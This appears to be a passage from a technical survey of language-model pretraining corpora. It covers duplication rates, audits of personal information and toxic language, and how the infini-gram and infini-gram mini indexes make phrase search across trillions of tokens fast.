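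The amount of duplication also depends heavily on where the text comes from. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a corpus from German academic websites, reports that removing exact copies reduced 786 million texts to 111 million. The corpus combined many crawls, which often fetch the same page again. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) compares an Armenian corpus with a Russian one from the same crawler. The same search for near-copies removed 22.4 percent of the Armenian documents and only 0.9 percent of the Russian ones. The paper attributes the difference to the character of Armenian news sites, which supply much of the corpus. Duplication rates for English web text are therefore a poor guide to rates in other languages.

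The makers of a corpus may not know how much repetition it contains, or may define repetition differently from the corpus's users. Langlais and colleagues called the number of duplicates in Common Corpus negligible. But *Under the Influence* (2026) removed duplicates from a sample of about 10 billion of its tokens, and only 53 percent of the tokens remained.

Some developers now treat the number of copies as information worth keeping. According to *Olmo 3*, it is a weak sign of quality, since people tend to repost good text. The developers removed the copies anyway and later repeated the documents that a classifier rated highly. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a European Portuguese corpus whose developers kept one document from each group of near-copies and stored a weight based on the group's size. They capped the weight for very large groups, which are often spam or boilerplate. Duplicate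 counts in training mixes of this kind will include repetition that the developers added deliberately, as in The Pile.

### Personal information

WIMBD uses regular expressions to search for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The pattern for phone numbers, for instance, matches groups of three, three and four digits. Further rules discard likely mistakes, such as a number with "ISBN" nearby, which probably identifies a book.

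Elazar and colleagues then checked up to 100 matches of each type in each corpus by hand. They multiplied the share that were correct (the detector's precision) by the total number of matches to estimate how many real addresses and numbers the detector had found. The table gives these estimates for six corpora, with the precision in brackets.

| Corpus | Email addresses | Phone numbers | IP addresses |
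|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 7.6 million (99%) | 19.7 million (92%) | 0.8 million (56%) |
| OSCAR | 62.8 million (100%) | 107 million (91%) | 3.2 million (43%) |
| mC4-en | 201 million (92%) | 4.1 billion (66%) | 97.9 million (44%) |
| The Pile | 19.9 million (43%) | 38.0 million (65%) | 4.1 million (48%) |
| RedPajama | 35.2 million (100%) | 70.3 million (94%) | 1.1 million (30%) |
| The Stack | 4.3 million (53%) | 45.5 million (9%) | 4.5 million (55%) |

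About half of the supposed IP addresses were something else, often a program's version number, such as 3.8.10.1. In The Stack, more than nine in ten supposed phone numbers were wrong, because code is full of long numbers. Some estimates also rest on very little evidence. The estimate of about 1.5 million phone numbers in S2ORC is based on a single match that happened to be correct.

The paper concludes that mC4-en has the most personal information even relative to its size, but the published rates for C4, mC4-en and OSCAR are wrong because they divide each corpus's matches by the token count of one of the others. With the right token counts, OSCAR has the highest rate of email addresses, about 132 per million tokens against 75 in mC4-en. mC4-en still has by far the highest rates of phone numbers and IP addresses.

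A later audit casts more serious doubt on the phone number counts. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) ran WIMBD's detectors and their own on The Pile and checked 1,750 matches by hand. They found that WIMBD's precision for phone numbers was close to zero, whereas Elazar and colleagues had estimated 65 percent. Subramani and colleagues' detector checks that the area code exists and that no digit follows the number. From its results, they estimated that The Pile contains about 307,000 US and Canadian phone numbers, less than a hundredth of WIMBD's 38 million. Their estimates were much closer to WIMBD's for email addresses (12.6 million against WIMBD's 19.9 million) and IP addresses (4.4 million against 4.1 million).

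Different sampling may explain part of the gap. Subramani and colleagues drew matches from each of five types of source, including academic text and dialogue, while Elazar and colleagues drew theirs from a random sample of documents. The newer estimate is more plausible because its stricter rules exclude obvious errors such as 2147483647, which is common in program code and happens to begin with a Dallas area code. But its precision for phone numbers was only about 30 percent on average.

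Neither group measured recall, the share of the personal information in a corpus that the detector finds. They would have had to read documents in which the detector found nothing. Phone numbers in most foreign formats don't fit the patterns, and neither do names, home addresses or medical histories. A match may also be harmless, since many email addresses and phone numbers belong to public offices. Nor does a total show how often each item occurs, which can matter a great deal for privacy. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with the Enron emails in The Pile, in which researchers recovered about 1 in 600 of the addresses that occurred once and about 1 in 4 of those that occurred at least 50 times.

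Many makers of newer corpora remove these items before release. EleutherAI replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in the Common Pile with placeholders. *The German Commons* (2025) describes replacing these as well as credit card and bank account numbers. Counting matches in such a corpus would mostly measure what the filter missed, plus any false matches by the new detector. Text that the filter removed by mistake is harder to detect. For example, the makers of the first Dolma filtered it with WIMBD's detectors, so they may have removed harmless numbers that looked like phone numbers.

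Pattern matching isn't enough to tell whether information is private. A conference paper and a bank statement may both contain a name and an employer, but only the paper is meant for the public. The developers of Olmo 3 tried to distinguish such cases in their academic PDFs. They had one language model look for sensitive information on each document's first page and another identify the type of document, then applied rules to the results. This removed 4.9 percent of the documents. Text inside images needs another method. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of the image dataset CommonPool, found pictures of invoices with customers' names and addresses, which a search of the captions would miss.

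### Toxic language

Elazar and colleagues measured toxic language by searching for terms from a published list and by running a simple classifier, trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter, on every sentence. A single hit marked the whole document as toxic. The classifier marked from 1.1 percent of documents in LAION-2B-en to 16.5 percent in OpenWebText. In C4, the list marked only 0.01 percent of documents, as expected after Google's word filter, but the classifier marked 5.75 percent.

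The word list marked 17 percent of documents in peS2o, a collection of academic papers, as toxic, the highest share of any corpus. Document length explains much of this. A typical paper in peS2o has twenty times as many tokens as a typical page in C4, so it has many more chances to contain a listed term. Per million tokens, peS2o has about 136 mentions of potentially offensive terms, while OpenWebText has about 477. Document length also affects the classifier's results. If the classifier wrongly flagged one sentence in a thousand, it would mark about 1 percent of documents with ten sentences and 18 percent of those with two hundred. Elazar and colleagues manually checked their matches for personal information, but they don't report precision for either measure of toxicity.

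They also computed the average sentiment of sentences that mention particular genders, religions and races. Most averages were neutral or slightly positive, but those for terms containing "black" were lower in every corpus they examined. The makers of The Pile had earlier found slightly negative averages for most such terms, probably because they used a different method, scoring only the words that occurred most often nearby.

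More recent work uses language models to judge whole pages. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) used GPT-4 Omni to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The labels distinguished toxic pages, which promote harm, from topical ones, which discuss it, such as a news report on an attack or advice on preventing suicide. On 491 pages that two experts had labeled, the model's precision for toxic pages was 87 percent and its recall 79 percent. Recall was only 61 percent for hate and violence, and 57 percent for conspiracy theories and similar material. The 491 pages were chosen to include many harmful ones, so precision could be lower on ordinary web pages, where harmful text is rarer.

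The model labeled 2.1 to 4.1 percent of the pages in these corpora as toxic and 3.4 to 10.6 percent as topical. A word list can't separate toxic pages from topical ones, as the filter for C4 showed.

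## How can a phrase be found among trillions of tokens in milliseconds?

WIMBD's counting programs scan the whole corpus for each new analysis, which can take hours even for C4. That is too slow for someone looking up one sentence after another. An index makes such lookups fast, but it has to work for phrases of any length, including ones its builders didn't anticipate.

### Why not store every count?

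One approach is to count every n-gram in advance and store the counts in a table. Researchers at Google did this in 2007 for n-grams of up to five tokens, using two trillion tokens of text, and got about 300 billion entries. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Infini-gram* that a table of the 5-grams in a 1.4-trillion-token corpus would take up 28 TB, or 20 bytes per token of the corpus. That table also couldn't give counts for phrases longer than five tokens, such as "The ferry leaves at nine.", which has six.

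Liu and colleagues write that such tables grow almost exponentially with n, which can only be true for short n-grams. Each additional token multiplies the number of possible n-grams by the vocabulary size, but a corpus of *N* tokens contains at most *N* n-grams of any one length, so the number of entries levels off once nearly all the n-grams are different. The entries still get longer, and each length needs its own table. Older collections limited their size by stopping at five tokens and often by leaving out rare n-grams, so they can't help find a sentence that occurs three times.

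### The suffix array

A suffix array is a list of every starting position in a text, sorted by the text that follows each position. It stores no counts. Udi Manber and Gene Myers introduced it in 1990, and Gaston Gonnet had independently come up with the same idea a few years earlier.

Take the text "banana$", where the dollar sign marks the end and sorts before every letter. A suffix is the part of the text from some position to the end. The suffix at position 1 is the whole text, the one at position 2 is "anana$", and so on up to position 7, where only "$" is left. Sorting the seven suffixes alphabetically gives this table:

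| Row | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | $ |
| 2 | 6 | a$ |
| 3 | 4 | ana$ |
| 4 | 2 | anana$ |
| 5 | 1 | banana$ |
| 6 | 5 | na$ |
| 7 | 3 | nana$ |

The suffix array is the middle column: 7, 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. A program doesn't need to store the right-hand column, because it can start reading the original text at any of these positions.

Wherever "ana" occurs in the text, a suffix begins with "ana", and sorting puts all such suffixes next to each other. To count "ana", a program only has to find the first and last of these rows. It starts in the middle, at row 4, where "anana$" begins with "ana". To find the first row, it tries row 2, where "a$" comes too early, and then row 3, where "ana$" begins with "ana". To find the last row, it tries rows 6 and 5, which both come too late. The matching rows are 3 and 4, so the count is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2, which includes both occurrences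 even though they share a letter. The middle column gives their locations, positions 4 and 2.

The same procedure can show that a phrase is absent. Any suffix starting with "nab" would be sorted between "na$" in row 6 and "nana$" in row 7, but those rows are adjacent, so "nab" does not occur in the text.

Every comparison halves the number of rows left, so searching a text of *N* characters or tokens takes about log₂ *N* steps, which is 3 for "banana$" and about 41 for 1.4 trillion tokens. Doubling the corpus adds one step. Counting a query of length *L* can take O(*L* + log *N*) time, meaning that the time grows no faster than this sum. The simple search described above can take O(*L* · log *N*) time, because it may compare the query from its first letter at every step. Reaching the lower figure requires extra information about how much text neighboring suffixes have in common, which Infini-gram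 doesn't use. The length of the query hardly matters in practice, because disks deliver data in blocks of about 4,000 bytes, and fetching a block takes far longer than comparing a phrase with its contents.

### How infini-gram applies this to trillions of tokens

Jiacheng Liu, the lead developer of Infini-gram, recounts its origin in *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025). He was studying why large models finish familiar sayings in the usual way even when told not to. He wanted to know whether this depended on how often a saying occurs in the training data, but he found no convenient tool for counting it. He knew suffix arrays from programming contests, where they have up to a million elements. A pretraining corpus needs about a million times as many. In the earlier work on suffix-based language models that Liu and colleagues list, the largest corpus had 9 billion tokens.

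The infini-gram index has two main parts. The first is the token array, which is the corpus with every token replaced by a number. Each number takes two bytes, which allows for about 65,000 different tokens. That is enough for the Llama 2 tokenizer, which most of the indexes use, but infini-gram's *Indexing Custom Datasets* warns that tokenizers with larger vocabularies won't work. A reserved number separates the documents, so if one page ends with "the ferry" and the next begins with "leaves at nine", a search for "ferry leaves" will not match.

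The second part is the suffix array, which holds one pointer for each token. Each pointer must be able to address any byte in the token array. A four-byte pointer can address only about 4.3 billion bytes, or 2.1 billion tokens, while a five-byte pointer is enough for about 550 billion tokens. With two bytes for the token and five for the pointer, the index takes seven bytes per token, or 9.8 TB for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

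Smaller files record where each document begins and where it came from. Without them, the program would have to read outward from a match until it reached a separator, and some documents have 20 million tokens. Liu and colleagues call the size of these files negligible, which is true of their early indexes. The RedPajama index is 8.9 TiB, close to seven bytes per token, according to infini-gram's *Python Package*. But the index of the DCLM web pages is 33 TiB, or about 8.4 bytes per token, most likely because it stores more information about each page.

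Building the array involves constantly jumping around in the text, so the token array has to fit in memory. The program divides a large corpus into shards and builds a suffix array for each. The instructions recommend shards of at most 0.4 tokens per byte of memory. A machine with 512 GiB can therefore handle about 220 billion tokens at a time and would need seven shards for RedPajama. Liu and colleagues built the RedPajama index in about 48 hours on a machine with 128 processors and 1 TiB of memory.

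To count a phrase, the program searches all the shards at the same time and adds up the counts. This works for any indexes that share a tokenizer and have no documents in common. The index for the model OLMo 2 32B Instruct, for example, consists of 4.34 trillion tokens of web pages, 234 billion from other pretraining sources and 35 billion from later stages of training. The indexes for two other models in the family differ only in roughly the last 35 billion tokens, so the two large parts need to be built only once. Someone who removes documents from a corpus can also index the removed documents and subtract their counts from the old ones.

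### Searching from disk

A 10 TB index is far too large for the memory of an ordinary server, so infini-gram leaves it on disk. That makes the disk the slowest part of the search. Each of the roughly 40 steps requires reading a pointer and then the text at that position, so a search takes about 80 reads, and each read depends on the one before.

Infini-gram speeds up the search by fetching data before it is needed. After any step, the search continues in either the upper or the lower half of the remaining rows, so the program can work out the 14 rows (2 + 4 + 8) it might read in the next three steps. It requests all 14 pointers at once, along with the text it might need in the next step, and most of this data goes unused. Liu and colleagues report that fetching ahead makes searches about five times faster on average. It also uses up the disks' read capacity, so Liu had to switch it off for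 the public API, where many people's queries compete for the same disks.

Liu and colleagues timed searches on a computer with eight processor cores, an ordinary solid-state disk and no graphics processor. Counting a 5-gram took 14 milliseconds on average in The Pile and 19 in RedPajama, which is almost four times as large. Counting a 1,000-token phrase took equally long. The index stays on disk, but searching it still uses memory. The operating system keeps an eight-byte entry in memory for each 4 KB block of the index that any search has read, and these entries can take up about 20 GB for a 10 TB index. Liu's server ran out of memory every few days until he moved to a larger one.

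Later programs are faster. Yoneda and colleagues report a large improvement in exact lookups, and *Cascade* (2026), which builds suffix arrays on graphics processors, was a median of about 33 times faster than infini-gram in searches of a small sample of Dolma, though only about twice as fast for the longest phrases. The gain matters to researchers who need millions of counts, but not to a person typing in one phrase, for whom 20 milliseconds is already too short to notice.

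### What a user can ask for

Infini-gram has six types of query. The times below are averages for RedPajama, and the first three are for 5-grams. The limits are the default settings.

| Query | Average time | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a phrase occur? | 19 ms | Exact |
| How likely is the last token of a phrase, given the tokens before it? | 30 ms | Exact |
| Which tokens follow a phrase, and how often? | 39 ms | Estimated from a sample if the phrase occurs more than 1,000 times |
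| How likely is a token, given the longest preceding context that occurs in the corpus? | 135 ms | Exact |
| Which tokens follow that longest context? | 180 ms | Estimated from a sample above 1,000 occurrences |
| Which documents contain a phrase or a combination of phrases? | Not reported | Exact for a single phrase; see below for combinations |

The fourth and fifth types come from the language model that infini-gram is named after. That model predicts the next token from the longest match it can find.

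An example in the Python documentation uses The Pile's validation set, which has 394 million tokens. "Natural language" occurs there 257 times and "natural language processing" 76 times, so "processing" follows "natural language" about 30 percent of the time. In the same documentation, an estimate from a sample of about ten occurrences is higher, at 96 times, or 37 percent.

To retrieve documents, the program first returns the range of matching rows in each shard. For "natural language processing", the range runs from row 365,362,993 up to, but not including, row 365,363,069, which again gives a count of 76. The user can then open the document for any of these rows. The program counts occurrences, so a document that contains the phrase three times has three rows.

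Searching for a combination of phrases is harder than searching for one. Users can join phrases with AND and OR, but OR binds more tightly than AND, the reverse of the usual rule in logic. A search for "ferry OR boat AND strike OR delay" finds places where either of the first two words is near either of the last two. The suffix array helps little with AND because it groups the occurrences of each phrase together but sorts them alphabetically by the text that follows, rather than by position. The program therefore has to go through the lists for both phrases to find occurrences that are close together.

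To keep this manageable, infini-gram requires the phrases to be no more than 100 tokens apart, though users can raise this limit to 1,000 on the public service. In the validation set, "natural language processing" occurs near "deep learning" 6 times with the 100-token limit and 14 times with the 1,000-token limit. An article that mentions one phrase in its introduction and the other in its conclusion may not count.

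The second limit can cause much larger errors. If a phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the program examines a random sample of them and scales up the result. In the documentation's example, "this AND that", the default setting gave an estimate of 982,128, more than the number of times "this" occurs in the text (739,845). A sample ten times as large gave 430,527. Examining every occurrence gave the exact count, 480,107.

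Sampling can also produce a count of zero for a common combination. Suppose two words each occur five million times and are close together in 2,000 places. A sample of 50,000 occurrences of each word contains one in a hundred. If the program draws the two samples independently, each of the 2,000 pairs has a one in 10,000 chance of being in both. The program will most likely find no pair and report zero. If it finds one, it will report 10,000. infini-gram's *API Endpoint* warns that a search for "birds AND oil" may return zero for this reason. The response includes a field that says whether the count is approximate, which researchers should check before using these combined counts.

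### What counts as the same phrase?

Infini-gram matches tokens, not letters, so it first splits the query into tokens with the tokenizer its developers used for the corpus. A search for "a" counts only the token for an "a" that begins a word, not every token that contains the letter.

For example, the Llama 2 tokenizer turns "University of Washington" into three tokens, each of which includes the space before the word, and the RedPajama index contains this sequence 2,349,754 times. The true number of mentions must be higher, because "UNIVERSITY OF WASHINGTON" and versions with two spaces between the words consist of different tokens. When the name comes right after an opening bracket or at the beginning of a new line, there is no space before "University", so the tokenizer will generally use a different first token and the search will miss it. A search can also overcount. If the tokenizer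 happens to split a long word after its first few letters, a search for those letters can match the beginning of that word.

Exact search misses variations in capitalization and punctuation, so researchers search for several variants of a phrase. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a study of what models say about themselves, searched for each phrase with and without an initial capital, and with both straight and curly apostrophes if it contained one, then added the counts. A phrase such as "don't worry" needs four searches. These would still miss the phrase if it were in all capitals or had a line break in the middle.

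Long passages are especially easy to miss because they contain more places where two copies can differ. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), which counts copies of book passages in training data, therefore searches by sentence. Most counts stayed the same as passages grew to about forty words, but a 140-word paragraph typically returned zero. The count for a passage this long is a minimum, because every match is a real copy but some copies are missed.

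A program may also record a failed search as a zero if it doesn't check for errors. The documentation doesn't guarantee that the public service will always be available, and it advises programmers to check each response for an error message before reading the count. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* recommends a check for presence. A simple one is to search for a phrase known to be in the corpus right before or after searching for the phrase in question.

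### Which corpora can the public search?

Anyone can use infini-gram through a web page or through an API, an interface for programs, without paying or registering. The API had answered more than 700 million queries by July 2025. In 2026 the documentation lists 13 indexes, including these:

| Index | Documents | Tokens | Size on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B Instruct, pretraining and later stages | 3.16 billion | 4.61 trillion | 35 TiB |
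| OLMo-mix-1124, the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2 | 3.08 billion | 4.58 trillion | 35 TiB |
| DCLM-baseline | 2.95 billion | 4.34 trillion | 33 TiB |
| Dolma 1.7 | 3.40 billion | 2.60 trillion | 20 TiB |
| RedPajama | 931 million | 1.39 trillion | 8.9 TiB |
| The Pile, training part | 211 million | 383 billion | 2.5 TiB |
| C4, training part | 365 million | 198 billion | 1.3 TiB |

The other six indexes cover two more OLMo models, a small sample of Dolma, and The Pile's validation set. The last two are each indexed with two tokenizers. The four indexes for OLMo 2 and its relatives largely overlap, because DCLM-baseline makes up about 94 percent of each. The list doesn't include FineWeb, Essential-Web or Dolma 3.

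These token counts are higher than most of those given earlier for the same corpora because the Llama 2 tokenizer splits text into smaller pieces. The right total for calculating a frequency is infini-gram's own, which the service returns for an empty query.

The index should also match the model's training data. *Who Put the I in AI?* used Dolma 1.7 in place of OLMo 2's training data, and notes that its rates are therefore approximate. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* used OLMo-mix-1124, which is the right pretraining corpus but omits the other text used in a short final stage of training. The indexes named after particular models include that text.

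Indexes can also be withdrawn. infini-gram's *CHANGELOG* (2024) announced that Dolma 1.7 would replace version 1.6 that July, so researchers who had published counts from the older version could no longer reproduce them through the API. Users can avoid this by downloading an index and running infini-gram themselves. Amazon, which stores the files, charges about $0.09 per GB for the transfer, or between $800 and $900 for RedPajama. A compressed alternative, the FM-index, uses much less disk space.

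### Two quadrillion counts that nobody has seen

Liu and colleagues say that their indexes of Dolma, RedPajama, The Pile and C4, with 5 trillion tokens in all, amount to a table of at least 2 quadrillion unique n-grams. This figure is calculated from document lengths, not from a count of the n-grams.

The six tokens of "The ferry leaves at nine." contain six 1-grams, five 2-grams, four 3-grams and so on, down to a single 6-gram. That makes 21 n-grams. In general, a document of *m* tokens contains *m*(*m* + 1)/2, or about *m*²/2 if the document is long. Liu and colleagues had *N* = 5 trillion tokens in *D* = 6 billion documents. If all the documents were equally long, each would have *N*/*D* tokens, and the total number of n-grams would be

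*D* · ½(*N*/*D*)² = *N*²/(2*D*) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁵.

Documents of unequal length can only increase this total, because one long document contains more n-grams than two documents half as long.

However, this is a minimum for all n-grams, not for unique ones, and the four corpora overlap and contain many copies. The conclusion is still very probably right, because a few enormous documents are enough to support it. The encyclopedia of 28 million tokens that Elazar and colleagues found in The Pile contains about 400 trillion n-grams by itself, nearly all of them unique, since a run of thousands of words rarely occurs twice in one book. Five such books would bring the total to about 2 quadrillion.

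The index stores the text and the sorted positions, not these counts, but a program can compute any one of the counts from them on request. Computing all 2 quadrillion, one after another at 20 milliseconds each, would take more than a million years.

A program can find repeated passages faster without queries. Identical passages end up in neighboring rows of the suffix array, so the program can go through the array from top to bottom and mark every place where two neighbors begin with the same text. Liu used this method to find the repeated passages that were cut from Dolma 3, processing 10 trillion tokens in about a day. But the method finds only repetition, and the list of passages it produces is far too long for anyone to read.

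For almost everything else, a user has to know what to look for. Someone who wants to find medical histories in RedPajama can search for "was diagnosed with" and get a count in a fraction of a second, along with the location of every match. The matches will include news reports, obituaries and novels, and will omit medical histories that are worded differently.

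## How small and cheap can a complete index be?

Infini-gram's indexes are larger than the text they cover. RedPajama's index is about 9 TiB, which is affordable to store. But the text of all the pages in Common Crawl is about 1,000 TB, or one petabyte (PB), and few researchers could pay to store an index larger than that.

Xu and colleagues compare four kinds of index by dividing the size of each by the size of the raw text.

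| Kind of index | Largest text indexed | Index size relative to the text | Size for 1 PB of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix automaton | 1.3 TB | 29 times | 29 PB |
| Suffix array | 12 TB | About 6 times | 6 PB |
| Elasticsearch | 35 TB | About 2 times | 2 PB |
| FM-index | 83 TB | 0.44 times | 0.44 PB |

A suffix automaton is a network in which every phrase of the corpus has its own path. WIMBD's search engine, Elasticsearch, uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word.

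The figure for the suffix array is for one that stores each byte of text with a five-byte pointer, or six bytes in all. Infini-gram instead has one pointer per token. It uses seven bytes per token, and a token of DCLM-baseline stands for nearly four bytes of text, so the index is only about 1.8 times as large as the text. Yoneda and colleagues built an infini-gram index of FineWeb-Edu that took up 9.9 TB for 6.7 TB of text, a ratio of 1.5. An infini-gram index is 3.5 times as large as the tokenized text, which takes up two bytes per token.

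For The Pile and DCLM-baseline, the FM-index takes up between a fifth and a quarter of the space the original infini-gram index required. This saving is smaller than the index's developers suggest. The Allen School, the computer science school at the University of Washington, puts the new index at 7 percent of the original's size.

### How the FM-index works

Paolo Ferragina and Giovanni Manzini introduced the FM-index in 2000. Biologists use it to search DNA sequences. Before infini-gram mini, the largest natural-language corpus that Xu and colleagues knew to have an FM-index was 13.4 GB.

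The FM-index starts from the same sorted suffixes as a suffix array. Here are those of "banana$" again, with the rows now numbered from 0 and an extra column for the letter just before each suffix. Nothing comes before the whole text, so its row has the end marker $ in that column.

| Row | Starting position | Letter before | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | a | $ |
| 1 | 6 | n | a$ |
| 2 | 4 | n | ana$ |
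| 3 | 2 | b | anana$ |
| 4 | 1 | $ | banana$ |
| 5 | 5 | a | na$ |
| 6 | 3 | a | nana$ |

The third column reads "annb$aa" from top to bottom. This is the Burrows-Wheeler transform of the text, which dates from 1994 and was originally a method for compressing files. It rearranges the letters of the text and tends to group equal letters together. In an English corpus, for example, most suffixes that begin with "he ferry" come after a "t", so the transform has a long run of t's in those rows.

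The program also keeps a small table, C, of how many letters in the text sort before each letter. For "banana$", C[$] = 0, C[a] = 1, C[b] = 4 and C[n] = 5. Each value is also the first row of the suffixes that begin with that letter.

With the transform and this table, the program can go from any suffix to the one that starts one letter earlier. If the transform has the letter *c* in row *i*, the longer suffix is in row

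LF(*i*) = C[*c*] + rank(*c*, *i*),

where rank(*c*, *i*) is the number of times *c* occurs in the transform above row *i*. Row 5, for instance, contains "na$" and has an "a" before it. There is one other "a" higher up in the transform, so LF(5) = 1 + 1 = 2, and row 2 is indeed "ana$". The formula works because putting the same letter in front of several suffixes doesn't change their order. The suffixes "$", "na$" and "nana$" come in that order, and so do "a$", "ana$" and "anana$". This step is called the last-to-first mapping.

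To count "ana", the program reads the query from last letter to first and tracks the range of rows that match so far. It starts with all seven rows, written [0, 7), where the second number is the first row outside the range. For each letter, it applies the formula to both ends of the range.

| Letter added | Matched so far | New start | New end | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 1 + 0 | 1 + 3 | [1, 4) |
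| n | na | 5 + 0 | 5 + 2 | [5, 7) |
| a | ana | 1 + 1 | 1 + 3 | [2, 4) |

The last range contains two rows, so "ana" occurs twice. For "nab", the letter "b" gives [4, 5), and adding the "a" gives [2, 2), which is empty, so the program can stop and report zero.

Each step counts how often a letter occurs in the first part of the transform, and reading through that part every time would be far too slow. A wavelet tree counts bits instead. In the version that infini-gram mini uses, frequent letters have shorter codes. For "banana$", the codes could be 0 for "a", 10 for "n", 110 for "b" and 111 for the end marker "$". The first level of the tree holds the first bit of each letter's code in the transform "annb$aa", which gives 0111100. The second level holds the second bit for the letters whose codes continue (0011), and the third holds the last bits for "b" and the end marker (01).

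To count the n's among the first four letters, the program first counts the 1s in the first four bits of the top level, 0111. There are three, so it reads the first three bits of the second level, 001. The two 0s there are the two n's. A large index also stores running totals, so the program doesn't have to read all the earlier bits.

In the real indexes, the wavelet tree takes about 2.1 bits for each eight-bit character, or 0.26 times the size of the text. The unequal frequencies of the characters, which Xu and colleagues give as the reason, explain only part of this saving. Frequencies alone would leave English at more than four bits per character, and the transform doesn't change them because it only rearranges the text. The rest probably comes from the runs of equal letters in the transform, which produce long runs of equal bits.

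### Finding the place and rebuilding the text

The range [2, 4) gives the number of matches but not their positions in the text. A full suffix array would give them, but it is the largest part of the index, so the FM-index keeps only a sample of it. Suppose it keeps the starting positions for rows 0, 3 and 6. Row 3 is in the sample, so one match is at position 2. Row 2 is not, so the program follows the mapping back one letter to row 6, which has position 3. The other match is therefore at position 4. Infini-gram mini keeps the position for one row in 32, and finding a position typically takes at most a few dozen steps.

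The index doesn't contain the original text either, but the program can rebuild the text from the last letter to the first. In row 0 of the transform it reads "a". The mapping leads to row 1, where it reads "n", and then to rows 5, 2, 6 and 3, where it reads "a", "n", "a" and "b". In reverse order, the six letters spell "banana".

To rebuild a passage from the middle of a corpus, the program needs a row to start from, so it keeps a second sample that gives the row for every 64th position in the text. The two samples account for the difference between 0.26 and 0.44. Sparser samples would make the index smaller, but each match would take longer to locate and display.

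### Building infini-gram mini

Infini-gram mini, by Xu and colleagues, won a best paper award at EMNLP 2025, a leading language processing conference. It is based on SDSL, a software library that, according to the Allen School, nobody had maintained for almost ten years. SDSL ran every step of index construction on a single processor. Infini-gram mini divides each step among many processors, which cut the time to index an 8.7 GB file from 5,847 seconds to 324, an 18-fold speedup. Peak memory fell from 75 GB to 24 GB.

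The first version of the paper, from June 2025, reports indexing 46 TB of text in 50 days on one machine with 128 processors and 2 TiB of memory. The index covered The Pile, DCLM-baseline and the Common Crawl snapshots from January to March 2025. By the published version that November, the total was 83 TB in 99 days. Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (2025), gives the details.

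| Corpus | Text | Index | Days on one machine | Shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, training part | 1.3 TB | 0.6 TB | 1.3 | 2 |
| DCLM-baseline | 16.7 TB | 7.5 TB | 12.6 | 25 |
| Seven Common Crawl snapshots, January to July 2025 | 65 TB | 29 TB | 85 | 109 |

Sorting the suffixes took between two thirds and four fifths of the indexing time for the shards that Xu and colleagues timed. Repeated text slows this step because the program has to compare two copies of a passage until it reaches a difference. Sorting took 11.6 hours for a shard of The Pile and 8.2 hours for a slightly larger shard of DCLM-baseline, a gap that Xu and colleagues attribute to the many duplicates in The Pile.

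Infini-gram mini indexes bytes rather than tokens, so a query can begin or end in the middle of a word. The index is not tied to token boundaries, so it finds mentions of "University of Washington" that follow a bracket or line break, which infini-gram usually misses. Searches are still case-sensitive.

Byte counts also make frequencies easier to compare, because corpus size doesn't depend on a tokenizer. In examples from the infini-gram mini documentation, the university's name occurs 893,632 times in the January 2025 crawl and 3,202,538 times in DCLM-baseline. Per terabyte of text, it is about twice as common in DCLM-baseline. Much of that difference may be due to language, since DCLM-baseline is an English corpus and the crawl includes other languages.

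### What the smaller index costs in speed

An FM-index search takes one step per letter, and each step needs several reads from scattered places on the disk. These are the average times for counting a string, in seconds:

| Length of query | The Pile | January 2025 crawl | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bytes | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 100 bytes | 0.70 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 bytes | 4.8 | 8.0 | 25 |

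On The Pile, infini-gram took 13 or 14 milliseconds for both a 10-byte query, which is only a word or two, and a 100-byte query. That made it 8 times as fast as this program for the short query and more than 50 times as fast for the long one. Displaying a match is also slow, because the program has to rebuild the text letter by letter. A 3,000-byte passage takes 1.9 seconds from The Pile and 4.5 seconds from DCLM-baseline, even though the program works on up to ten pieces at once.

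Searching for two phrases near each other, which infini-gram allows, is impractical with this index because the program would have to find the position of every match of both phrases, and finding each one takes many steps.

The delay matters mainly to researchers who need many counts. Searching DCLM-baseline for a million 50-byte strings, one after another, would take about 20 days with infini-gram mini. At infini-gram's speed of about 20 milliseconds per count, it would take less than six hours. But infini-gram mini needs only about 30 MB of memory to load all its indexes, according to Liu.

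Yoneda and colleagues tested infini-gram mini independently, though they were comparing it with their own tool, SoftMatcha 2. Their machine had 128 processors and half as much memory as Xu and colleagues had. Infini-gram mini took 22.2 hours to index 273 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. It did not finish indexing the full 1.4 trillion tokens within their time limit, whereas infini-gram finished in 61.2 hours.

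This result is less damaging because the smaller sample contains about 1.3 TB of text, which means infini-gram mini ran slightly faster per terabyte than in Xu and colleagues' own run on DCLM-baseline. At that rate, indexing all of FineWeb-Edu would take four to five days. A byte index takes longer to build than a token index because it requires sorting about five times as many suffixes.

The same test gives an idea of the trade-off between space and speed. The table lists the time within which 95 percent of exact searches finished.

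| Tool | Index for 6.7 TB of text | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram mini | About 3 TB, if built at 0.44 times the text | 152 ms, on a fifth of the corpus |
| Infini-gram | 9.9 TB | 11 ms |
| SoftMatcha 2 | 21.6 TB, including the raw text | 0.34 ms |

SoftMatcha 2 needs only one disk read per exact search because it keeps a coarse outline of its index in memory. Some of its extra space also supports features that the other two lack.

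The speed of infini-gram mini depends heavily on whether the operating system already has the needed parts of the index in memory. On a sample of 8.6 billion tokens, Yoneda and colleagues measured a query time of 239 milliseconds when they cleared this memory before each query and 33 milliseconds when they did not. Clearing it hardly changed the query time of the original infini-gram.

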